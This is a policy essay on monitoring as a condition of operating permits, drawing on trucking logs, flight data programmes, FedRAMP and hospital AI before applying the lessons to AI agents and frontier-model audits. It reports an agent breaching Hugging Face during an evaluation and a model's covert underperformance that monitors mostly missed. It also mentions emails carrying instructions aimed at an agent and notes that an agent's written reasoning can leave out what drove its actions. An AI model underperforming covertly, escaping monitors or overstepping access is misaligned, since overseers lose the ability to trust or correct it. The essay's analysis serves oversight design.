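The benefit of enforcing the hours rules depends on how many crashes fatigue causes, and estimates vary widely. OOIDA's *The Truth about ELDs* (2021), a leaflet from an association of small truckers that opposes the mandate, cites federal data linking fatigue to 1.4% to 1.8% of fatal truck crashes. A federal study of crash causes attributed 13% of truck crashes to fatigue. *Unravelling the Complexity of Irregular Shiftwork, Fatigue and Sleep Health* describes that figure as probably too low, because investigators struggle to establish afterwards whether a driver was tired. The Congressional Research Service mentions estimates of up to 20% for truck and bus crashes.

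Suppose crashes caused by fatigue fall by 43%, in line with the violations, while those caused by unsafe driving rise by 26%. The last column gives the share of crashes that unsafe driving would have to cause for the two effects to cancel out.

| Share of crashes caused by fatigue | Fall in all crashes from less fatigue | Share caused by unsafe driving that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 0.7% | 3% |
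| 13% | 5.6% | 22% |
| 20% | 8.6% | 33% |

The calculation overstates the mandate's benefit, because a driver who slept badly can be exhausted within the legal hours. A moderate increase in speeding could cancel even this overstated benefit.

The promised benefit of 26 fewer deaths was also too small to detect reliably in national statistics. Large trucks are involved in more than 4,000 fatal crashes a year, and chance alone could easily move a count of that size by about 125 in either direction. Later research on road deaths found no reduction after the mandate and possibly an increase, but this does not prove that the devices saved nobody.

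Companies that chose electronic logs before they were compulsory seem to have done better. In research on eleven companies, trucks with the logs had 11.7% fewer crashes overall than trucks without them. The research found no difference in fatigue-related crashes, but the samples were too small to settle that question. OOIDA's leaflet cites the fatigue finding but leaves out the overall difference and the small samples. Companies that buy monitoring equipment voluntarily may also train their drivers better, so this result does not show what happens when the law requires it.

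Japan's compulsory breath tests for commercial drivers, introduced in 2011, were similarly disappointing. *Trend in Alcohol-related Crashes*, which covers 1995 to 2020, found that the share of truck drivers' crashes involving alcohol had been falling for a decade and stopped falling at about the time testing began. Drivers who did not have to take the tests followed a similar trend, so the tests probably didn't cause the change. Truckers took the test only at the start and end of work, so a driver who drank in the middle of a shift could pass both times. Those away from the office could also report their own results.

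### When the monitor itself is dishonest

Electronic logs proved easier to falsify than regulators had hoped. Manufacturers certify their own devices, and the FMCSA adds them to a public register. On 12 November 2026 the agency announced that it had removed 121 devices, and manufacturers withdrew another 12, according to Land Line's *A 'historic' crackdown*. The register had listed about 1,050 devices in May.

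Officials found that some companies could phone a support line to erase driving time and invent rest periods while the truck was moving. Others uploaded false logs during a roadside inspection. Some logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, because someone had recorded a long drive as taking too few hours. Running a simple check for impossible speeds would have caught those logs.

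If companies were already using such devices in 2018, some of the fall in violations may reflect better forgery rather than greater compliance, though nobody knows how much.

Truckers with a revoked device must go back to paper logs or logging software until they replace it. The replacement deadline is 12 January 2027, and one of the 121 devices has already returned to the register, according to Land Line's *ELD reinstated after feds pull over 100 devices from approved list* (2026). Guthrie reports in *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals* that the main associations of large carriers and small truckers, which disagree about the mandate, now both want devices certified before sale, so in this case monitoring created a new need for prior approval.

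### Flight data and protected crews

Airlines have analysed data from routine flights for decades. The aircraft records its speed, height, engine settings and many other measurements. Software then searches the recording for "events", in which a measurement passed a set limit. An approach might count as an event if the aircraft was still descending too fast at 1,000 feet. Analysts look for patterns across many flights, and the airline can then change its training or procedures.

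Such programmes keep learning separate from discipline. NBAA's *How to Start a Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Program*, guidance from the US business aviation association, describes a "gatekeeper" who may interview a crew about what the recording does not explain. The gatekeeper may be a line pilot but should not be a manager who can fire or discipline anyone. Non-punitive monitoring was to become an international standard in January 2005 for operators of some commercial transport aircraft, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004).

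The most detailed trend here comes from corporate jets in a programme modelled on those of the airlines. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that unstable approaches, in which the aircraft is not properly set up for landing by a certain height, fell from 12.8% of approaches in the programme in 2006 to 4.5% in 2009. *Safety in Numbers* (Darby, 2010) reports that the rate fell by 36% in 2009 alone.

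This looks like a large improvement, but the programme was growing, and its new members may simply have been better pilots. Suppose the original members still had a rate of 12.8% in 2009 but made up only a fifth of the flights, while the newcomers had a rate of 2.4%. The average would be

0.2 × 12.8% + 0.8 × 2.4% ≈ 4.5%

even though nobody had improved. Following the same operators from year to year would settle this. Some real improvement seems likely, since crews were getting feedback on exactly these approaches, but the published averages cannot show how much.

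Unstable approaches are also only a precursor to harm. A crew in one should break off the landing and try again, which pilots call a go-around. Darby (2013) reported that events of all kinds kept becoming rarer up to 2011, but crews were still landing from unstable approaches when they should have gone around, a problem the analysts could see clearly but had not solved. When the programme later began monitoring how closely crews followed new guidelines for safe landings, the Flight Safety Foundation reported no significant change at first.

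Protection from punishment is only part of the reason airlines monitor flights. The recorder collects data whether or not the crew wants to report a mistake, and the international standard requires some operators to have a monitoring programme. The data can also save money. *Flight Data Monitoring (FDM)*, from the aviation safety reference SKYbrary, lists lower fuel use and fewer unnecessary repairs among the benefits.

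Protecting pilots from punishment matters more for what the airline learns. A recording can show that a crew landed too fast, but the pilots may be the only people who know that air traffic control had asked them to hurry. They are unlikely to volunteer this if they could lose their jobs. US airlines also brief the regulator every quarter on trends and planned corrections without handing over the data, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. This encourages openness, but the regulator has to trust the airline's analysis. No available comparison of otherwise similar programmes with and without protection shows how large its effect is.

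The pilots' arrangement would need some changes for driverless taxis. A remote operator who admits to approving a bad manoeuvre deserves much the same protection as a pilot, but a company that hides what the operator said does not.

### Continuous validation in government cloud security

Cloud services need approval from a programme called FedRAMP before US federal agencies can use them. FedRAMP is moving from periodic assessment to continuous evidence.

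Under the old FedRAMP route, a provider assembled hundreds or thousands of pages on its security controls, hired an independent assessor and found a federal agency willing to sponsor it. After that, assessments were yearly. The new route, FedRAMP 20x, replaces the long checklist with "key security indicators". Providers choose how to meet each indicator and run automated checks to show that they still meet it. Agencies can look at the results at any time in an online "trust center". Providers also no longer need a sponsor, as FedTech's *FedRAMP 20x Is Live. Now What?* (2026) explains.

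Independent assessors still examine a service before FedRAMP certifies it, but the provider must now also keep supplying evidence for the service to stay certified. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services with release of 2026* (2026) reports that providers must use automation to update their certification packages whenever something changes. Services that break the new rules will lose certification once the last grace periods end in February 2028, according to Mondaq's *Time For A Change* (2026). The old authorisations are due to end in December 2028.

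The early results mostly concern speed and feasibility. In the first pilot, in 2025, FedRAMP received 26 complete applications but had finished reviewing only 13 by the end of the phase. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* says the applications' quality ranged from extremely high to "terribly confusing". The second pilot, for services handling more sensitive data, attracted 14 qualifying applications, and FedRAMP had authorised nine by late April (FedRAMP, 2026). Assessors liked working closely with providers but were unsure how deeply they should test.

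Automation alone does not explain the faster approvals. Before the new route opened, FedRAMP had moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog of old applications, and FedRAMP (2025) reports that it cut the final review of those applications to under 30 days. Adding reviewers may have sped up approvals as much as better evidence would have.

It is still unknown whether agencies are safer. FedRAMP says the new approach improves security, but its accounts of the pilots include no comparison of breaches or of the time providers take to fix known flaws. In May 2026 most agencies had not yet reviewed a single 20x package, so government staff had left much of the new evidence unread. Both routes will run side by side until the end of 2028, which gives the government a good opportunity to compare them. It would need to account for the first volunteers probably being more capable than average.

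### Hospitals often do not check their AI

Outside such schemes, organisations might not measure performance at all. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, for example to identify patients likely to deteriorate. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested for bias.

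These figures probably overstate how common continuous monitoring is. A hospital that tested a model only once, before switching it on, could truthfully say it had evaluated the model but would miss any later drift. The answers are also self-reported. But the survey is three years old, and practice may have improved since.

Hospitals with healthier finances and those in larger health systems were more likely to run local tests. A small hospital may have bought the same software as a large one but have nobody who can check it. If the law simply required every hospital to monitor its software, many would struggle to do more than complete the paperwork.

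### Effort moves to what is measured

Any permit based on indicators will give operators a reason to meet the indicators in ways that make operation less safe. The truckers who drove faster are the clearest example. Similarly, if a taxi operator can lose its permit over hard braking, its engineers may make the software brake more gently, even when it should brake hard.

One remedy is to measure harm as well as behaviour. Injuries accumulate slowly, but an operator can less easily improve its injury figures by shifting effort elsewhere. Another remedy is to rotate the indicators. Suppose the example taxis record ten kinds of behaviour, and after each quarter ends the authority picks three at random. The operator cannot concentrate on those three, because it doesn't know which they will be. If the operator keeps the data for all ten, the authority can still calculate a trend for any of them.

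Truckers lose money when they have to wait at a warehouse, whatever the device measures, so rotation does not remove their reason for cutting corners. Scott and colleagues suggested more flexible hours rules so that a loading delay would cost a small company less.

### Reports fall when they are punished

Reported incidents can fall because a system is safer or because people are reporting fewer of them. Suppose a fleet has 100 near misses a month and staff report 80. If managers start punishing the staff involved and reports drop to 40, the official figures will show a 50% improvement even though the fleet still has 100 near misses a month.

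Protected reporting helps, but an authority cannot promise to ignore every incident that a company reports. It can make concealment the more expensive choice. A company that thinks only about money will report an incident if

r < q × c

where r is the penalty after an honest report, c is the penalty for hiding the incident and q is the chance that it comes out anyway. If the penalty after a report is $10,000 and a fifth of hidden incidents come to light, the penalty for hiding one has to exceed $50,000. Records from outside the company raise q, so a smaller penalty is enough. The Cruise case suggests that the penalty should also cover reports that are technically on time but leave out the most important fact.

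### Alarms that nobody answers

Detection prevents harm only if somebody responds. In 2025 FedRAMP tried to message cloud providers about a federal emergency order on cybersecurity. According to FedRAMP (2026), the messages systematically failed to reach them because providers had neglected their inboxes and ticketing systems. Providers now have to receive and deal with such messages to keep their certification, and FedRAMP sends tests to check that they can.

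That remedy is cheap and sensible. A taxi authority could copy it, for example by sending each operator an unannounced test alarm every few months and requiring someone with the power to stop the fleet to reply within ten minutes.

Too many alarms can be as bad as none. If each of the 1,000 taxis raises one false alarm a day and the fleet has one real fault a week, staff see 7,000 false alarms for every real one. At a minute each, they would spend about 117 hours a week looking for a single fault. Most people would start dismissing the alarms without reading them. An operator should therefore have to report what share of its alarms were real and how long staff took to respond, and fix or remove alarms that are nearly always false. If nobody answers one of the few alarms that indicate immediate danger, the taxi should stop taking passengers.

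### Too few people to read the data

Authorities can collect much more than they can examine. The example fleet's saved clips come to about 156 hours of street video a day. If a reviewer can watch attentively for six hours a day, the authority would need 26 reviewers every day to watch everything once.

The trucking regulator, the FMCSA, has had a similar problem with far simpler data. Its November crackdown on logging devices took hundreds of hours, according to the US Department of Transportation, and came years after the mandate. The National Transportation Safety Board had warned the agency about false logs in 2024 (Gallagher, 2026, *FMCSA keeps pressure on non-compliant ELD vendors*). Roadside inspections are also infrequent, which may be why violations by independent owner-operators levelled off at about 5% to 6% of inspections rather than disappearing.

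Better-organised data can reduce the work of reviewing. In FedRAMP's second pilot, reviews went faster when providers used consistent machine-readable files and stated clearly what would count as a failed check. Software can then do the routine comparisons, and people can examine the failures and a random sample of the rest.

An authority still needs people who can challenge the software's results. A fee of one cent per mile would raise $500,000 a year from the example fleet, enough for a few analysts, and the revenue would grow with the amount of driving they oversee. Without such funding, an authority may seldom use its powers.

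### Fixed costs favour large firms

Suppose a monitoring system costs an operator $2 million a year, mostly for software and specialists. That is 4 cents a mile for the 1,000 taxis. An operator with 20 taxis, covering a million miles a year, would pay $2 a mile for the same system and would probably go out of business.

Record-keeping is expensive in trucking too. FMCSA's *Hours of Service (HOS) of Drivers Regulations* (2025) estimates that it takes drivers 35.6 million hours a year, worth about $1.3 billion. This includes drivers who still use paper logs, so it doesn't measure the added cost of electronic ones. In FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours*, the small truckers' association says electronic logging devices cost more than they are worth, while the large carriers' association defends them because they improve compliance. Both could be right, because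 the devices could improve compliance without making trucking safer.

Small firms also carry more of the risk when a monitoring product fails. Under the trucking rules, a company that bought a registered device in good faith has to pay for a new one if the regulator revokes the device's registration, and its truck can be ordered off the road if it misses the replacement deadline. FreightWaves' *79 ELDs revoked since January. 12 more just hit the list* (2026) points out that the manufacturer has already been paid. Requiring manufacturers to refund buyers would give them a better reason to sell devices that keep accurate records.

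Exempting small operators from monitoring would be a poor solution. In trucking, they broke the hours rules more often than large companies did, both before and after the mandate. A shared service would be better, like the one in the corporate-jet programme, where an outside company analyses the flights of many operators. None needs its own team, and each can compare itself with the others. A city's small taxi fleets could pay by the mile for a common logging and analysis service. The authority would have to approve that service before anyone relied on it, because one fault in its software would corrupt every fleet's records.

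## Can the same conditions be applied to general-purpose AI agents?

Unlike a driverless taxi, which does one job, an AI agent built on a language model can do many because it calls software tools such as email, databases and payment systems. A regulator or customer could apply the same conditions to an agent with a narrow job and fixed permissions, but applying them to the underlying general-purpose model is much harder.

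A hypothetical agent that pays a company's bills shows the differences. It reads invoices that arrive by email, checks each against the purchase order, asks a manager to approve large amounts and tells the bank to pay. Nannini and colleagues list finance agents like this among nine common categories of agents, along with those that screen job applicants or write code.

### Permissions in place of an operational design domain

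The taxis' operational design domain is a list of roads, weather and speeds. Nobody can write a complete list in advance for the invoice agent, because its surroundings are mostly text and anyone can email it anything, including instructions aimed at the agent itself.

The operator can, however, list what the agent is able to do. Srivastava proposes an inventory of every action a system can cause, with limits that do not depend on the model's output. For example, the payment software might refuse any payment above €5,000 without a manager's approval. An auditor can check such a limit automatically. But the agent could pay 200 fraudulent invoices of €4,900 each, or €980,000 in total, so the software also needs a daily limit.

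The same model might run a hospital's booking system and a programmer's assistant. A fault in the model could affect every system that uses it, but testing the model alone does not show whether any of those systems is safe. Srivastava therefore assesses the "configured system", which is the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and setting. Three model versions, ten prompts and eight tools that can each be on or off give 3 × 10 × 2⁸ = 7,680 configurations, too many to test thoroughly.

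The configuration can also change within minutes. An operator who rewrites a prompt or adds a tool must then work out whether the EU AI Act's rules on substantial modifications require a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues point out that the model and the agent may come from different companies with different legal duties. The agent's provider may therefore have to answer for a system whose most important component another company can change.

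Harm may appear only in another organisation's records. If the invoice agent mistakenly emails a supplier to cancel an order, the operator's log shows an ordinary sent message and the loss appears in the supplier's accounts. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the agent was taking part in an internal OpenAI evaluation. Investigators of such a breach need records from both companies.

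### The trace of one payment

A trace is the linked record of the steps an agent took on one task. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes OpenTelemetry, a shared vocabulary in which each model call and tool call is a "span", or timed step. The table follows one payment, assuming the operator uses a model hosted by an outside vendor.

| Step | What a full trace contains | Who holds it |
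|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The agent's standing instructions, the task and the invoice | Operator; the vendor has whatever the operator sends to the model |
| Model version | The model name the operator requested and the name the vendor reported | Operator and vendor, but only the vendor knows whether the model behind the name changed |
| Model call | The complete text sent to the model, and its reply | Operator and vendor |
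| Approval | Who approved the payment, when, and what they saw | Operator |
| Tool call | The command to pay €7,200 to a certain account | Operator |
| Result | The bank's receipt | Bank and operator |
| Outcome | Whether the right supplier got the right amount | Bank and supplier |

The research tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) records most of the operator's part, including the text assembled before each model call, every tool call, and every change to the agent's memory and files. Researchers can therefore see what information the agent had instead of guessing from its final output. The tool records both model names because a vendor's name for a model may not always refer to the same underlying model.

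Storage is a much smaller problem than for taxis. Suppose a task takes 50 model calls, each adding 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to what the agent has to read. If the operator saves the full text of every call, it stores

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens

or about 10 megabytes at 4 bytes per token. Saving only the new text each time takes 0.4 megabytes. Confidentiality is harder, because the trace may contain contracts, bank details and private emails.

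The bank's receipt is especially valuable because it comes from outside the company. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) notes that a heartbeat shows only that an agent has reported recently. To judge an action, an auditor needs the record that authorised it and, where one exists, a receipt from the service that carried it out. A tamper-evident log would reveal changes to the operator's entries, but the bank's records could reveal a payment that was never logged.

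Tasks that pass between agents are harder to reconstruct. In the system described in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, each agent writes its own log, so anyone following a request has to join several logs. Passing a common trace number from agent to agent would make this easier. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends a lasting identity for each copy of an agent. If 40 copies of the invoice agent are running and the log names only the type, an auditor cannot tell from it which copy made a payment.

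An outsider harmed by an agent may not know who operates it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes that a trusted authority place distinctive text where the agent will read it. When the agent passes the text to its model, the model's vendor can find it in its records and identify the customer's account. This works only if the vendor cooperates and the text reaches the model in recognisable form. It does not work if the operator runs an open model on its own computers, because no vendor then has a record of the text.

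### What a model's written reasoning can show

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, which can help investigators. If the invoice agent writes "the order number is missing, but the sender says it is urgent" and then pays, investigators have found a likely weakness.

But the written reasoning does not record the network's whole calculation. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that logs can include only the reasoning that the system exposes while it runs. That reasoning may also leave out something that influenced the action, or contradict the action.

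*Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) found that small language models contradicted themselves when checking other models' answers. Some correctly wrote that an answer broke a rule and then marked it as compliant. One model's reasons clearly supported its scores in only 69% of cases. Another's did so in 93%, but in a separate test its verdicts were right only about half the time, so coherent reasoning does not prove that a decision is correct.

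As with the missed cyclist, investigators can edit the inputs and rerun the task. Suppose the agent writes that it paid because the amount matched the order, and it pays in 18 of 20 reruns. If it pays in only 3 of 20 after investigators delete the word "urgent" from the email, the word clearly mattered, even though it doesn't appear in the written reasoning. Operators should therefore keep the written reasoning, but a permit should depend mainly on what the agent did.

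An agent's behaviour may be getting harder to understand. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) says that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that the reasons for their actions are increasingly difficult to understand. AVERI supports compulsory audits of all frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

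### Certificates that change when their assumptions do

The most detailed proposal for such audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), whose lead author also works at AVERI. The paper calls for independent auditors with access to confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover whole companies, because an unreleased model can cause harm inside the company, and thieves can steal a model that passes every test.

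Different claims would need checking at different times, mainly according to how quickly the facts behind them change.

| Type of check | What it covers | Invented example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic, perhaps once or twice a year | Governance, safety culture, security and plans for handling incidents | "The safety team can delay a release" |
| After an event | Training runs, further training, releases and incidents | "We tested this version for dangerous cyber skills before release" |
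| Continuous and automated | Configuration, drift, user behaviour and how the model responds through its public interface | "The filter against cyberattacks is on for every customer" |

Brundage and colleagues describe "live certification", in which each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. It would also define what counts as a material change. If monitoring detected such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed it. For example, if a developer turned off a filter for one group of customers, the claim about that filter would lose its status immediately, without affecting the claim about the developer's safety team.

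Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on what makes a change material. Suppose a developer makes 20 changes a month at random times and each review takes three days. If every change triggers a review, two reviews are open on average, and the chance that none is open at a given moment is

e^(−2) ≈ 14%

The certificate would then be fully valid only about one day in seven. If only a tenth of the changes count as material, it would be fully valid about 82% of the time. A high threshold keeps the certificate useful, but it also lets more small changes through without a review.

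Another obstacle is that the company's records may be incomplete. An auditor may examine every file the company provides and still not know about a disabled safety feature, or about an employee who has carried a model out on a USB stick. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewarding whistleblowers, and tracking how the company uses its computing power so that it can hide less unaudited training.

Auditors also need information that would be dangerous or commercially damaging if it leaked. One possible solution is a "data diode", a link that sends out a small, agreed amount of information and lets nothing back in. It could confirm that a data centre is still running the audited model without revealing the model. Auditors could also work inside the company permanently, as regulators do at large banks and US nuclear plants.

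Qualified auditors are also too few, and they may hesitate to criticise a company that chooses and pays them. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend accreditation, an independent body to inspect the auditors' work, and research into other ways to pay them.

They propose a cautious timetable based on four levels of assurance. All frontier developers would start at the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, and the leading companies would aim for the second level soon. The two highest levels require ongoing monitoring that detects changes, which is not yet feasible. Periodic and event-triggered audits could therefore start well before full live certification.

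The proposal also focuses on developers of closed models and does not directly address the companies that build products on them. The model's developer could pass every audit even if the company using the invoice agent gave the agent access to the wrong bank account.

### Language models as monitors

People cannot read every trace from thousands of agents, so operators increasingly ask other language models to check them. Dussert's GovLLM software turns such checks into a continuous compliance score. For each answer, AI "judges" give a score from 0 to 1 on criteria such as privacy, transparency and human oversight. The software then calculates

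S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where s is the score on each criterion and w is its weight. The weights add up to 1.

GovLLM lets the operator set a minimum score for each criterion, because a total can hide a serious weakness. With five equally weighted criteria, a model that scores 0.3 on privacy and 1 on the rest still gets a total of 0.86. If the minimum for privacy is 0.6, the software stops sending work to that model. A person must approve a new model before it enters service, and the software suspends the model if its score later falls too far. When the judges disagree strongly, GovLLM refers the decision to a person.

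The score's reliability depends on the judges' accuracy. Dussert tested four small models as judges on 49 example answers, each with four yes-or-no questions. Averaged over three question orders, the judges agreed with the answer key between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Changing the order cut the best judge's score on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%.

Giving each criterion to the judge that handled it best raised agreement to 72.6%. Dussert chose the judges using the same examples that measured agreement, so the result on new examples would probably be lower. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, and larger ones may do much better. Each criterion had at most ten examples, and experts have yet to validate the answer key. Dussert also has not tested the automatic suspension on data from real use.

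A judge with a respectable accuracy score can still raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 payments break a rule, and a judge is right 70% of the time about both good and bad payments. It flags 70 of the 100 bad payments and 2,970 of the 9,900 good ones, so only about 2% of its alarms are real. Even if it were right 99% of the time, half its alarms would be false.

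People ultimately have to validate the judge, but they do not have to check everything it checks. They can review a random sample of payments, including ones the judge approved, and use the results to correct its error rate, as in the monitoring method of Zhang and colleagues. They can also plant known violations. If the judge catches 240 of 300 planted bad payments, it detects about 80% of that type. Neither test is conclusive, since reviewers may miss the same errors as the judge, and planted violations cover only failures somebody has thought of.

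Stronger models do not remove the problem. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly missed covert underperformance by one of its models. An automatic judge is therefore best used to find cases for review, alongside hard limits on what the agent can do. Without regular human checks, the judge's score should not be enough to keep a permit valid.

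### What the law asks of frontier developers

American laws on frontier AI require far less evidence than live certification would. California's SB 53, for example, relies partly on incident reports. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that leads to injury or major property damage.

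Under the statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, an incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. It doesn't have to include a trace or the number of similar tasks that ended safely, so the reports, like the federal crash reports on vehicles, can't be used to calculate a failure rate. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, developers also send the state assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, but they write these assessments themselves.

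New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). That is shorter than California's normal deadline, but the duty to report still begins only after an incident.

A law that the Illinois governor signed in July 2026 adds independent audits. Starting in 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The auditor can catch a false claim before it leads to an incident, but a model released the day after an audit might not be checked for a year. All three state laws focus on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*),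 so they don't cover most failures of an invoice agent.

The proposed federal SAFE AI Act would come closest to continuous assessment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, even internal deployment. The commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed resident evaluators with "employee-like access", though his would be independent.

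Resident evaluators could notice changes that an annual auditor would miss. However, testing before deployment is still a check triggered by an event, and an on-site evaluator does not guarantee steady data from models in use. The bill is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law.

| Rule | Evidence the authority or auditor gets | How it falls short of continuous assessment |
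|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Incident reports and quarterly risk assessments | The developer supplies the evidence, and the reports do not give a failure rate |
| New York's RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | Reports begin only after an incident |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Incident reports and, from 2028, annual independent audits | A model may change many times between audits |
| Proposed SAFE AI Act | Tests by resident government evaluators | Tests centre on the decision to deploy, and the bill is not law |

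The wording of a reporting duty can also exclude important evidence. The proposed federal AI Kill Switch Act would require incident reports within 15 days, but only for incidents that involve systems companies offer to others and that occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast. The bill came two days after the Hugging Face breach but would probably not have required a report of it, because the breach involved an unreleased model and began during a test.

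Even an evaluator based at the developer would not normally see the invoice agent's tools, approvals or bank receipts. To get continuous evidence about that agent, an authority would need the company using it to keep the trace and the bank to confirm the payments.
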